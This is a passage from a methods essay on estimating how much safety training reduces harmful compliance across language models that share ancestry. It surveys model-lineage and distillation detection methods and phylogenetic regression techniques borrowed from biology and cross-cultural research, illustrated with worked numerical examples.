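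Shuffling the units of a stolen model can defeat these tests, so Zhu and colleagues built a more robust one. It matches the units using two sets of internal signals and checks whether the two matchings agree. The test also works across architectures, and they used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but for the 141 independent pairs they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be.

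A tiny p-value shows that two models are related, but not how closely. The p-values for Llemma and Vicuna, both descendants of Llama 2, are too small for a computer to represent. A large p-value doesn't mean that two models provide independent evidence about a training recipe. Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture on the same data from different random starting weights. The tests correctly classified the models as independent, but as evidence about the recipe they would be near-duplicates.

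### Reconstructing the tree

Knowing that ten models share a base is not always enough. If one of them had safety training and three others descend from that model, all four have the training in their history. Finding these subfamilies requires working out which models descend from which.

With the weights in hand, this can be easy. Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small trees of seven or nine models by repeated fine-tuning, and joining the models with the closest weights recovered every link between parent and child, though not its direction. Their own method is for cases where the weights are unavailable but the service reports how probable the model finds a given text. Fine-tuning on a task makes a model find that task's examples more probable, and its children inherit the increase. For a candidate parent f and a model m, let δ be the average change in log-probability from f to m on the examples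 for one task. The true parent should show a large increase on one task, the one that produced m, and no change on the others. The score is therefore

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|),

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest changes over all the tasks and δ_min is the smallest.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes base model R on mathematics to make model G, then fine-tunes G on translation to make model C. Compared with R, C has gained 0.5 on mathematics and 0.4 on translation, so R's score as C's parent is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Compared with G, C has gained only the 0.4 on translation, so G scores 0.4 and is the better candidate. An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

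The method identified 74 percent of parents correctly when it used the actual training examples, and 56 percent when it used other examples of the same tasks. Naming the base model as the parent of every model gets 32 percent right. Someone without the training data should therefore expect nearly half the links to be wrong, even if they know the base model and the full list of tasks.

The method also assumes that no model is missing from the set and that no model has two parents, which rules out merged models. Suppose G in the example was never published but has two published children, C and D. The algorithm would probably attach both directly to R. If G's developer had given it safety training, the tree would not show why C and D both refuse dangerous requests. Companies rarely publish every intermediate checkpoint, so missing parents must be common.

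Someone may also take credit for a model by presenting its grandparent as its parent. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test for such false claims by checking whether the difference in weights between a model and its claimed parent accounts for the difference in their behaviour. They prove only that a true parent must pass this check, so it can refute a claim of parentage but not confirm one.

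### Comparing outputs

Many models are available only as a service that returns text. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a measure from population genetics for such cases. They give two models the same unfinished texts many times and record how often each continuation appears. If P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of text g that are a, the similarity of the models is

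S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²),

where each sum runs over all texts and continuations. S is 1 if the models' continuations have identical frequencies and 0 if they have none in common.

Suppose there are only two texts. The first model continues "The sky is" with "blue" 80 percent of the time and "clear" 20 percent, and the second does so 60 and 40 percent of the time. The first always continues "She fed the" with "cat", while the second is split evenly between "cat" and "dog". The top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.06. The sums of squares are 1.68 and 1.02, so

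S = 1.06 / √(1.68 × 1.02) = 0.81.

The distance between the models is −ln S = 0.21, and a standard algorithm from genetics turns a table of distances into a tree.

Yax and colleagues chose 128 texts with 32 continuations each. Using texts about mathematics, they recovered the exact tree of five Mistral descendants whose history was public, but with computer code they put the root in the wrong place. Among 111 open and 45 closed models, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters, while Falcon, OPT, Pythia and GPT-3 were more mixed. Several of these models were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the measure was probably detecting shared data. Chat services also add hidden text to each prompt, so the models no longer continue the same text.

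*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether two models agree more than unrelated models do. The paper reports over 90 percent precision (the share of claimed links that are real) and 80 percent recall (the share of real links that the test finds). Precision depends on how many of the tested pairs are related. If half of them are, these figures mean that the test flags about 9 percent of unrelated pairs. With the same error rates, precision would be about a third if only one pair in 20 were related.

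What counts as a false link also depends on the purpose of the test. *Stemma* (2026), which presents another test of this kind, classes two models as unrelated unless they are the same or linked by derivation, however similar their training. That definition suits a dispute over ownership, but shared training data is a real link when the goal is to estimate how much two models repeat each other.

Other measures look at shared mistakes, which hard questions alone can produce. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, try to allow for this with a *behavioural entanglement index*. For models i and j and T questions, it is

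BEI = (1/T) Σ aₜ (Yᵢₜ Yⱼₜ − pᵢₜ pⱼₜ).

Yᵢₜ is 1 if model i fails question t and 0 otherwise, and pᵢₜ is the model's probability of failing a question of that difficulty. aₜ is the share of the other models that get the question right. If both models fail a question that 90 percent of the others get right, and each had a 10 percent chance of failing it, the question adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.89 to the sum. If both fail a question that only 20 percent of the others get right, and each had an 80 percent chance of failing it, the question adds 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.07.

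Kuai and colleagues applied the index to 18 models from six families, using 1,000 questions about biology and psychology, and found strong links within families such as Llama. A second measure, which counts identical wrong answers, also linked models from different companies. For example, it linked Claude 3.5 with GPT-4o, and the more recent GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one another. They suggest that models of the same period may share training signals, but say their analysis can't identify the cause.

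The correction for difficulty is incomplete because it assigns each question the same difficulty for every model. Two unrelated models that are both weak at psychology will fail together more often than the formula predicts. The index also depends on its weighting. Its rank correlation with how far models acting as judges overrated others on a mathematics benchmark was 0.44 with the weighting and 0.03 without it, and none of the four stronger weightings tested gave a significant result.

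### Detecting a teacher

Distillation leaves the hidden units in their own order, so it escapes the weight tests. One might simply ask which candidate teacher's texts the student finds most probable, but some texts are easy for every model to predict. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore compare the student with an earlier checkpoint of itself, R. If ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token, a candidate teacher's score is

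ℓ_R(teacher's text) − ℓ_S(teacher's text),

which is large if the student S has learned to predict that teacher's texts better than R could. Rawat and colleagues distilled models from three teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. With four candidate teachers, the score identified the right one every time. Without the earlier checkpoint, log-probability identified 29 percent of the students of one teacher and none of the others'.

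A closed service often provides neither log-probabilities nor old checkpoints. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) use text alone to identify a student model's teacher in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. They replace each word with a tag for its part of speech and count the sequences of three to five tags that each candidate teacher tends to use. They then measure how close the student's text is to each candidate, relative to how close it is to the others. If the two closest candidates are nearly tied, the method gives no answer.

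They tested it on twelve models that other groups had developed further from students of DeepSeek-R1. It identified R1 for all twelve, using two sets of mathematics prompts and two of conversation prompts, and didn't identify R1 for the two undistilled bases. Rawat and colleagues' method was also right about all twelve on mathematics, but on conversation it was right about none with one set of prompts and four with the other. When the "earlier" checkpoint was already distilled, this method got only three right on mathematics.

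Twelve successes out of twelve are weaker evidence than they seem, because all twelve models descend from two students of one teacher. Even twelve independent successes would be compatible with an error rate of about 20 percent. The method can also identify only the candidates on its list, and if one candidate has learned from another, their styles may be too similar to tell apart.

*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of distillation inference, found that tests on individual texts barely separated distilled models from independent ones, while tests that combined many texts separated them perfectly. It warns that a raw combined score still doesn't let a tester limit how often independent models are wrongly labeled as distilled.

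A teacher model's owner can detect distillation more reliably by planting a *watermark*, a hidden pattern that student models pick up. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports near-perfect detection from five queries, with no false alarms except with the weakest student. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested 100 secret keys on models that had never learned from the marked teacher, and the rate of false accusations matched the rate chosen in advance. But such tests require the secret key, and they can't detect distillation that happened before the owner began watermarking.

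### When similarity comes from the intervention

Output similarity alone can't show whether one model descends from another. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2, yet Zhu and colleagues found that its predictions differ more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models do. Unrelated models can also produce similar outputs, because their developers want the same behaviour and accurate models give the same right answers.

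Two models may also agree because both had the intervention. Suppose eight models share no ancestry. Without safety training, the models in each group of four would help with 20, 24, 28 and 32 percent of dangerous requests. Training one group lowers each of its rates by 10 percentage points, to 10, 14, 18 and 22 percent. Subtracting the untreated group's average from the treated group's average gives the correct effect, −10 points.

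Now a tester wants to adjust for ancestry but doesn't know it, so they assume that models with similar rates are related. The groups are 10 and 14; 18, 20, 22 and 24; and 28 and 32. Only the middle group contains both treated and untreated models, which average 20 and 22 respectively, so the estimated effect is −2. The adjustment has removed most of the effect because the intervention changed the rates used to form the groups.

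PhyloLM and the entanglement index compare individual answers instead of overall rates, but they too can make unrelated models look related if safety training teaches those models to refuse in the same words or fail the same questions. Safety training can also make a treated model look unlike its untreated sibling. The tester then misses a real link and loses one of the most useful comparisons in the data.

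The safest approach is to measure relatedness before the intervention, using the checkpoints the developers started from. Comparing the weights of the finished models is nearly as good, since it works even after extensive further training. Neither method can detect whether a developer later trained its model on the outputs of a teacher model.

If only the finished models' outputs are available, the tester can compare them on prompts unrelated to safety, such as unfinished mathematics or code. This reduces the intervention's effect on the measured similarity but may not remove it, because training can change a model's style on every topic. To check, the tester can compare two checkpoints of one model, from before and after safety training, with an unrelated treated model. If the later checkpoint is clearly more similar to the treated model, the measure is picking up the intervention.

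Measuring relatedness on prompts unrelated to the safety training does not help if that training consists of refusals written by one teacher model. Every treated model then has that teacher, so adjusting for it would remove the effect of the training. The tester should therefore record the shared teacher as part of the intervention, not as ancestry.

### Missed links and false links

Some errors will remain, and their consequences differ. In the twelve-model table with bases A, B and C, the within-base estimate was −3.0 points. Suppose the tester doesn't realise that A's only untreated model was built on A. Base A then has nothing to compare its treated models with and drops out, and the estimate from B and C is

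(0.75 × −4 + 1 × −3) / 1.75 = −3.4.

Suppose instead that the tester wrongly believes A and B to be the same base. Its treated models now average 12.5 percent and its untreated ones 25, so the estimate is

(2 × −12.5 + 1 × −3) / 3 = −9.3,

which is what the tester would have got by ignoring ancestry altogether. In a comparison within families, then, a missed link mostly costs data, whereas a false one can bring back the confounding that the comparison was meant to remove. In an analysis that merely adds up all the treated and untreated models, the confounding is there anyway.

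Wrong links also distort the standard error, which relatives on the same side of the comparison increase and relatives on opposite sides reduce.

| Error | Both models treated, or both untreated | One treated, one untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Missed link | Standard error too small | Standard error too large |
| False link | Standard error too large | Standard error too small |

A tester who wants a cautious standard error can include doubtful links between models on the same side and leave out doubtful links between models on opposite sides. Testing every pair without a strict threshold will produce many doubtful links. Twelve models form 132 possible teacher-student pairs, so a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would produce about six or seven false links even if no model had been distilled from another.

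Repeating the analysis with several plausible trees is better than relying on one. For the twelve models, the correct tree gives −3.0, and leaving out A's untreated model gives −3.4. Merging A with C gives −5.0, and merging A with B gives −9.3. The training reduces harmful compliance in all four analyses, but the size of the reduction depends mainly on whether A and B are different bases. If their weights are public, the tester can settle that with a single independence test.

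## Regression with a family tree or network of models

A researcher who has a family tree of the models can include the whole tree in the regression. Grouping models by base model uses only one level of it. Two models with the same base may also share a fine-tuned parent, and two base models may have learned from the same teacher model. Biologists developed these methods, and researchers who compare cultures and languages have since adopted them.

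Anthropologists call this difficulty *Galton's problem*, after Francis Galton, who raised it in the 1880s about a comparison of marriage customs. If twenty societies share the same two customs, one custom may lead to the other, or all twenty societies may have inherited both from a single ancestral society. The same problem arises with languages. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, mentions a correlation between the use of tone in a language and the presence of acacia trees. The trees presumably don't affect pronunciation. Neighbouring languages often inherited their sounds from a common ancestor, and their speakers live among the same plants.

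In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein imagined two groups of species that separated long ago. Within each group, two traits vary independently. One group happens to have higher values of both traits, so a plot of all the species shows a clear trend. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, credit the clarity of this picture with persuading biologists that their analyses needed the evolutionary tree. Felsenstein proposed analysing differences between relatives instead of the species themselves.

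### Independent contrasts

Suppose four developers build models on two unrelated bases, W and Z, and use different amounts of safety training.

| Model | Safety examples (thousands) | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 6 | 10 |
| W2 | 4 | 12 |
| Z1 | 2 | 27 |
| Z2 | 0 | 31 |

An ordinary regression gives a reduction of 3.9 points per thousand examples. Much of this reduction appears because W's descendants have both more safety training and lower rates than Z's.

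Felsenstein's method needs a tree with branch lengths. Let each base be three units from the root of the tree and each model one unit from its base. The method treats the outcome as drifting at random along the branches, a process known as *Brownian motion*. The change along a branch is zero on average, its variance is proportional to the length of the branch, and changes on separate branches are independent. Four models then give three independent differences, or *contrasts*:

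1. W1 minus W2 is +2 thousand examples and −2 points. One unit of drift separates each model from the base, so the variance is 1 + 1 = 2.
2. Z1 minus Z2 is +2 thousand examples and −4 points, also with a variance of 2.
3. The average of W1 and W2 minus the average of Z1 and Z2 is +4 thousand examples and −18 points. Each average has three units of drift from its base and half a unit from its two models, so the variance is 3.5 + 3.5 = 7.

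The slope comes from dividing each contrast's contribution by its variance:

(2 × −2/2 + 2 × −4/2 + 4 × −18/7) / (2²/2 + 2²/2 + 4²/7) = −2.6 points per thousand examples.

Using only the first two contrasts, which compare models on the same base, would give an estimate of −1.5. The method has therefore moved the estimate from −3.9 part of the way to the within-base estimate.

### Generalised least squares

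Researchers now mostly use *generalised least squares*, which Uyeda and colleagues note is identical to contrasts if the errors follow Brownian motion. The regression equation is

y = Xβ + e, with Var(e) = σ²V,

and the estimator is

β̂ = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y.

Here y is the list of scores. Each row of X holds a 1 for the intercept and one model's amount of safety training, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. V is the relatedness matrix, V⁻¹ is its inverse, and σ² is the variance that builds up per unit of branch length. If V has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula gives ordinary regression.

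The tree determines the entries of V. The entry for two models is the length of the path they share from the root, and the entry for a model with itself is its total distance from the root.

| | W1 | W2 | Z1 | Z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| W2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Z1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Z2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Two models on the same base therefore have a correlation of 3/4. With this V, the estimate is again −2.6, and it splits into a slope within bases and a slope between them:

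(4 × −1.5 + (16/7) × −4.5) / (4 + 16/7) = −2.6.

The 4 and the 16 measure how much the amount of safety training varies within and between bases, respectively. Accounting for the tree gives the between-base comparison one seventh of the weight it would have in an ordinary regression, because (4 + 3)/(4 − 3) = 7.

In biology, branch lengths usually stand for time, but it isn't obvious what they should stand for in language models. One candidate is the amount of computing used in training. By that measure, if two companies each built a model like Composer 2 on Kimi, the two models would have a correlation of about 0.25, because that is the base's share of the computing. But if the extra training is mostly about code, the correlation for compliance with harmful requests should be much higher.

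*Pagel's λ*, named after the biologist Mark Pagel, is a number between 0 and 1 that adjusts how strongly shared ancestry correlates the models in the regression. It multiplies every shared length in V and leaves the diagonal unchanged. At λ = 1 the researcher uses the tree as drawn, and at λ = 0 ancestry has no effect. In the example, λ = 0.5 reduces the correlation between relatives from 0.75 to 0.375 and gives a slope of −3.4. Researchers usually choose the λ that makes the residuals most likely. Because one λ applies to the whole tree, it can't correct a tree that overstates relatedness in one family and understates it in another.

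Estimating λ from the residuals instead of the scores matters because, as Uyeda and colleagues point out, ordinary regression assumes only that the errors are independent, not the data. If W's descendants complied less often only because their developers used more safety training, the scores would show a strong family resemblance, but the residuals would not once the regression had accounted for the training. No correction for ancestry would be necessary, although a researcher would generally have to fit the regression with the tree to find that out.

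### The twelve models with a tree

In the simplest tree for the twelve models on bases A, B and C, any two models on the same base have a correlation of ρ, and models on different bases have a correlation of 0. The estimated effect of safety training then depends on ρ.

| ρ | Weight of between-base comparisons, relative to ordinary regression | Estimated effect (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
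| 0 | 1 | −9.3 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −4.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | −3.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | −3.1 | 0.9 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 0 | −3.0 | 0.6 |

The weight in the second column is (1 − ρ)/(1 + 3ρ) for families of four. At ρ = 0 the regression ignores ancestry, and as ρ approaches 1 it gives the fixed-effect estimate. (The standard error ends up a little below the 0.69 of the fixed-effects regression because generalised least squares does not use up degrees of freedom on the three intercepts.)

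At ρ = 0.5 the estimate is still 50% larger than the within-base estimate, because a tree correction removes only part of the confounding by base. Like a random-effects model, it treats the differences between bases as noise unrelated to adoption. It therefore gives comparisons between bases a small weight instead of none, and some of the bias remains.

The leftover bias shrinks in large families. If each base had 40 models instead of four, in the same proportions and with the same averages, the estimate with ρ = 0.5 would be −3.2 instead of −4.5.

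Estimating ρ from the data doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the estimate can depend on how the random-effects model is fitted. For these twelve models, the fit that gave −3.0 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.98, and the fit that gave −8.2 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.06.

A better way to use the tree is to give each base its own intercept and have V describe only the relationships among models that share a base, which avoids double-counting subfamilies. Suppose one base has three treated models with harmful compliance of 10, 10 and 16 percent, and the first two come from the same fine-tuned parent. Their plain average is 12 percent. If the first two have a correlation of 0.8 after accounting for the shared base, generalised least squares gives each of them a weight of 1/1.8 = 0.56 and the third a weight of 1. The two near-duplicates together then count for about as much as one model,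 and the average rises to 12.8 percent.

### Models with two parents

A merged model doesn't fit into a tree. Biologists have the same problem with hybrids, and some now use *networks*, in which branches can rejoin. Bastide and colleagues (2018) extended the regression methods to networks and released software that implements them.

The usual rule for a hybrid is a weighted average. If a developer merges models a and b with weights α and 1 − α, the merged model h has the expected outcome

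αYₐ + (1 − α)Y_b.

Its entries in V follow from the same average. Say someone merges W1 and W2 with 70 percent of the weight on W1. The merged model's shared length with W1 is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7, and with W2 it is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3. Its own variance is

0.7² × 4 + 0.3² × 4 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 3 = 3.58.

This is below the value of 4 for the merged model's parents, because averaging cancels some of their separate drift. The merged model has a correlation of 0.98 with W1 and 0.87 with W2.

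If the developer trained the merged model no further, V has no inverse and the estimator cannot be computed. This happens because, under the averaging rule, the merged model's outcome follows exactly from its parents' outcomes and adds no evidence. In practice the outcome would not follow exactly, and the model may have had some training after the merge, so the researcher gives the merged model a short branch of its own. The regression also needs a treatment value for the merged model. If only W1 had safety training, 0.7 is more natural than 0 or 1.

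The averaging rule is a guess about behaviour, because a network's output isn't proportional to its weights. A merged model might comply with more harmful requests than either parent. Biologists call a hybrid that falls outside its parents' range *transgressive*. A researcher who suspects this can add a separate coefficient for the merged model and its descendants, but with only one merged model, that coefficient absorbs the model's score.

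*Evaluating Phylogenetic Comparative Methods under Reticulate Evolutionary Scenarios* (Morley, Lehmberg and Kong, 2026) tested how estimates change when a researcher uses a tree but the true history is a network. It simulated 1,000 networks, each with ten living species and one to three hybridisations. Traits drifted along the branches, and each hybridisation had a 10 percent chance of being transgressive. The paper then analysed the traits using a tree that kept only the parent that contributed more to each hybrid. Estimates of ancestral traits were only slightly biased on average, but they became less precise. The estimated rate of drift was too high by 1.9 on average, when the true rates ranged from 0.1 to 2. For traits that had evolved on trees, the estimated rate was too low by 0.5.

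That rate is the σ² in the regression, so an error in it distorts the standard error of an intervention's effect. Transgressive hybrids caused most of the overestimation. Without them, the tree methods tended to underestimate the rate because hybridisation averages out differences. Morley and colleagues did not simulate regressions, so their figures don't show how much an estimated effect would change. They also favoured the tree methods by giving them the correct tree and branch lengths.

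A distilled student can go into the network as a model with two parents, its base model and its teacher, if the researcher assumes a value for the weight α. The developer of a merged model chose α and may have published it, but nobody knows α for a student. The share of the student's training text that came from the teacher isn't a good substitute, because a few thousand well-chosen answers can change a model's behaviour more than a million others.

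The choice of α, the weight given to the teacher, affects the student's correlation with the teacher. Suppose a student's base and its teacher are unrelated, each lies four units from the root, and the student's own training adds one more unit. The correlation is then 0.21 if α is 0.2 and 0.58 if α is 0.5.

Different outcomes may also need different values of α, since a student can be close to its teacher in mathematics but not in refusals. It would be sensible to run the regression with several values, including zero. It would also be sensible to treat each checkpoint as a separate member of the network, because a student may have learned from one version of a teacher and not from the next. Even a correct α would describe only how the errors are related, so if the teacher passed on the safety training itself, X has to include that as a dose of the treatment.

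*Continuous trait analysis*, a guide to the network package PhyloTraits, assumes a fixed and correctly rooted network with branch lengths proportional to calendar time. Dates are the easiest of these to obtain for language models, but they don't measure how much a model has changed. Composer 2 and a hobbyist's weekend fine-tune could both appear a few months after the same base, and calendar time would treat them as equally distant from it, however much their training differed.

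### One adoption, many descendants

A more basic objection is that the intervention may enter the tree only once. Suppose a company safety-trains a checkpoint and five developers build on it, while five others build on an unrelated checkpoint that had no safety training. The first five models comply with 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 percent of harmful requests, and the others with 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 percent.

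Generalised least squares with ρ = 0.8 gives an effect of −20 points, with a standard error of 4.6 and a p-value of about 0.002. This p-value overstates the evidence for a treatment effect, because there was only one safety training run and every other difference between the two checkpoints also separates the treated models from the untreated ones. If one of two families is treated, it will have the lower rate half the time even when the treatment does nothing.

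The regression goes wrong because it has to estimate how much unrelated families differ using only the differences among relatives. The treatment variable has already absorbed the only comparison between families. This leaves the small variation within families, and the regression uses the assumed ρ to convert it into a guess about the variation between them.

Estimating λ makes this worse. The regression attributes the difference between the families to the treatment, so the residuals in each family average zero and show no family resemblance. The best-fitting λ is therefore 0, the regression treats the ten models as independent, and the standard error falls from 4.6 to 1.0.

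Uyeda and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating two unrelated traits that drifted along a tree with two main groups. They added a single large, independent jump to each trait on the branch leading to one group. The contrast between the groups became an extreme outlier, and larger jumps made the traits appear related more often. Generalised least squares and ordinary regression were both vulnerable, so they conclude that λ can't fix the problem. They argue that biologists have long misunderstood Felsenstein's example. In their view, it seems compelling because a coincidence on one branch is weak evidence of causation, and correcting for correlated errors doesn't change that.

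Maddison and FitzJohn had made a similar argument in 2015 about biological traits that are either present or absent. Thousands of mammal species have both fur and middle ear bones because they inherited them from one ancestor. Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, reproduced the problem on simulated trees of 100 species. In one set of 100 simulations, every species in one group had both traits and no other species had either. In the other set, every species in the group had one trait and no others did, while the second trait came and went repeatedly, but only within the group. The standard test compares a model in which the traits influence each other with one in which they don't. The model with influence received an average of 92.5 percent of the support in the first set and 99.96 percent in the second, and the model without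 it never had more support.

Boyko and Beaulieu argue that the problem is solvable and comes from a poor choice of alternative models. The standard test's independent model assumes that a trait changes at the same rate everywhere on the tree, so the model that links the traits can fit better just because it allows the rate to vary. When they added an independent model with rates that vary for hidden reasons, support for a link between the traits fell sharply. They also found that if some combinations of the traits never occur, the data can't determine the rates of change to and from those combinations.

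This is a good reply to the claim that tree methods must report false links. With a better set of models, a researcher may avoid concluding that safety training works when only one company has tried it, but that one adoption is still the only evidence about whether it works.

Where the intervention arose more than once, a researcher can check whether one branch accounts for most of the evidence. Uyeda and colleagues reanalysed a study of muscle fibres in 22 lizards, which had found that the proportion of fast fibres depends on how a species escapes predators. That explanation had fitted clearly better than the next-best one, but it also allowed a separate value for the horned lizards, which are unusual in many ways. They therefore fitted a model that combined the predator explanation with unexplained shifts wherever the data suggested them. The predator explanation kept a moderate weight,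 and the one well-supported shift was on the branch leading to the horned lizards. They concluded that the original finding held up, but with less evidence behind it than there had seemed to be.

For language models, the equivalent is to allow a jump on any branch where a developer changed many things at once or, more simply, to leave out each family in turn. Reporting the number of separate adoptions next to the number of treated models also helps. In the twelve-model table, six developers each decided to use safety training, so there are six adoptions. If the three treated models on base A had all come from one safety-trained checkpoint, there would be four.

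A large advantage of studying language models rather than lizards is that their ancestors may still exist. If the company in the first example kept its checkpoint from just before the safety training, a researcher can compare it with the one from just after. This still covers only one adoption on one base model, but the comparison no longer includes the other differences between two unrelated families.

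### Do models drift?

Brownian motion is a strange description of what developers do. They choose a target, such as refusing dangerous requests, and train until the model is close to it. Uyeda and colleagues raise the same objection in biology, where Brownian motion doesn't match the way biologists think about adaptation. The usual alternative is the *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, in which a trait drifts but is also pulled back towards an optimum. If the pull has strength k and the process has had time to settle, the correlation between two models is

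e^(−kd),

where d is the length of the path from one model to the other. For two models that are each one unit from their base, d is 2. A weak pull of k = 0.1 gives a correlation of 0.82, and a strong pull of k = 1 gives 0.14.

Ancestry matters less when every developer trains hard towards the same target. Felsenstein wrote in 1985 that the problem of shared ancestry would not arise if traits responded almost instantly to current conditions. Thorough safety training may remove a base model's tendency to help with dangerous requests. Its treated descendants would then resemble one another no more than they resemble other treated models. The untreated descendants would still resemble each other, so no single λ or k could describe both groups.

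The simpler method's estimate is right on average even if V is wrong, provided adoption is unrelated to the errors. A wrong V does make the estimate less precise and its standard error misleading. A researcher can recalculate the standard error with a cluster-robust formula and compare results from several versions of V, but no version of V removes the bias that arises when developers with strict targets take other precautions besides safety training.

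A small data set also cannot show reliably whether models drift or follow a target. In Morley and colleagues' simulations, all the traits drifted without any pull toward a target. The standard comparison still indicated a pull in 7 percent of cases when the history was a tree, and in 21 percent when it was a network that the researchers analysed as a tree. With one or more transgressive hybrids, it did so nearly half the time. In a study of merged models, apparent signs of a common target could therefore be effects of the merging.

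### When the tree is uncertain

So far we have assumed that the family tree is known. Linguists rarely have a single agreed tree for a language family, so some run their analysis on many. *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load*, a 2021 study of Australian languages, repeated its correlation tests on 1,000 highly likely trees that earlier work had reconstructed from words with a common origin. This gives a range of estimates that reflects uncertainty about the tree.

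Nobody has a comparable sample of trees for language models, so a researcher has to write down a few plausible ones and judge how likely each is. Averaging the estimates from these trees can mislead. For the twelve models, the estimate is −9.3 if A and B are the same base and −3.0 if they are not. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance that they are the same would get a weighted average of −3.6, which is not the estimate under either tree. Reporting both estimates is more informative.

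### Evidence from nations and languages

In cross-national research, accounting for ancestry often changes the conclusions. Nations resemble their neighbours and also the nations with which they share a cultural origin, as Tonga and Tuvalu do though 1,500 kilometres of ocean separate them. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 100 highly cited articles on economic development and cultural values. Only 42 percent of the articles on development and 8 percent of those on values contained even one analysis that tried to account for these similarities.

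Claessens and colleagues then tested the usual remedies on simulated data for 236 nations. They generated a predictor and an outcome with no causal connection, but made each of them similar among related or neighbouring nations. A sound test would find a significant relationship 5 percent of the time. These are the results for the strongest resemblance, where shared location or ancestry explained 80 percent of the variation in both variables:

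| Type of resemblance | Method | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring nations | No correction | 77% |
| Neighbouring nations | Separate intercept for each continent | 35% |
| Neighbouring nations | Average of the predictor within 2,000 km | 6% |
| Neighbouring nations | Correlation that declines with distance | 23% |
| Shared cultural ancestry | No correction | 36% |
| Shared cultural ancestry | Separate intercept for each language family | 32% |

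Random effects that followed a tree of the world's languages eliminated the excess false positives from shared ancestry. The 2,000-kilometre method worked for neighbours but was worse at detecting real relationships.

The language-family result suggests that sorting models by base is not enough. Intercepts for broad groups don't account for resemblance within the groups, and a base with thousands of descendants probably has many subfamilies. However, the success of the tree method doesn't contradict the twelve-model table. In the simulations, any match between predictor and outcome was accidental and equally likely to favour either conclusion. The simulations did not test what happens when an ancestor's features cause both the predictor and the outcome, as base A's popularity with careful developers might. A researcher whose data have both subfamilies and confounding by base needs both the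 intercepts and the tree.

Claessens and colleagues reanalysed twelve published correlations whose original results they had been able to reproduce. After they corrected for geography or ancestry, some correlations shrank by as much as half, and six of the twelve had intervals that included zero, four from the research on development and two from the research on values. This suggests that a good share of such correlations depend on treating nations as independent. It does not refute the original papers, as Claessens and colleagues acknowledge, because the reanalysis mostly repeated only each paper's first and simplest analysis. Wide intervals can also include zero when an effect is real.

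Their measure of cultural relatedness could be useful for models with mixed ancestry. Most nations have several languages, so for nations l and m they calculated

w = Σ p_lj p_mk s_jk,

where p_lj is the share of nation l's people who speak language j, p_mk is the share of nation m's who speak language k, and s_jk is how closely the two languages are related. The sum runs over every pair of languages. A model that is 70 percent one parent and 30 percent another could have its relatedness calculated in the same way.

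Jäger discusses a similar case in linguistics, the finding that languages with more speakers have a larger number of distinct sounds. The correlation looks strong worldwide, but within each large region it is weak, and it is positive in some regions and negative in others. Small languages and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in Australia, Oceania and the Americas. The twelve models show the same pattern, except that their within-group effects agree in sign.

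Both fields also have to account for contact, which a tree of descent leaves out. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) lists three reasons why societies are not independent: they share ancestors, they live near one another, and many of their traits vary together. Developers that copy each other's recipes are like neighbouring societies, even if their models share no weights. A developer that adopts one safety measure also tends to adopt others, so a regression on a single measure may pick up the effect of the whole set.

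No published study seems to have used this kind of regression to estimate the effect of a training or safety intervention on language models. The closest work is by Yax and colleagues, who built a tree of language models from the similarities between them and tested whether those similarities could predict benchmark scores. They condensed the table of similarities into 15 numbers per model and fitted a regression to roughly 100 open models. They trained the regression on all families but one and tested it on the family they had left out, so that it could not predict a model's score from the scores of its relatives. They report that the similarities do predict performance.

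So a tree could plausibly account for some of the variation in a study of safety training. But Yax and colleagues predicted scores without including an intervention. They also calculated similarity from the outputs of finished models, which safety training may have changed. A similarity of 0.8 in how two models continue a text need not mean a correlation of 0.8 in how often they help with a dangerous request. A researcher who used their table as V would at least need λ to rescale it, and enough separate families to estimate λ.

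## When one developer's intervention reaches another developer's models

Spillover occurs when an intervention on one model changes another model's rate of harmful compliance. The untreated models then no longer show what would have happened without the intervention. Spillover is different from correlation, where two models can have similar rates because they learned from the same teacher. That similarity would exist even if nobody had ever used safety training.

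### Own treatment and exposure

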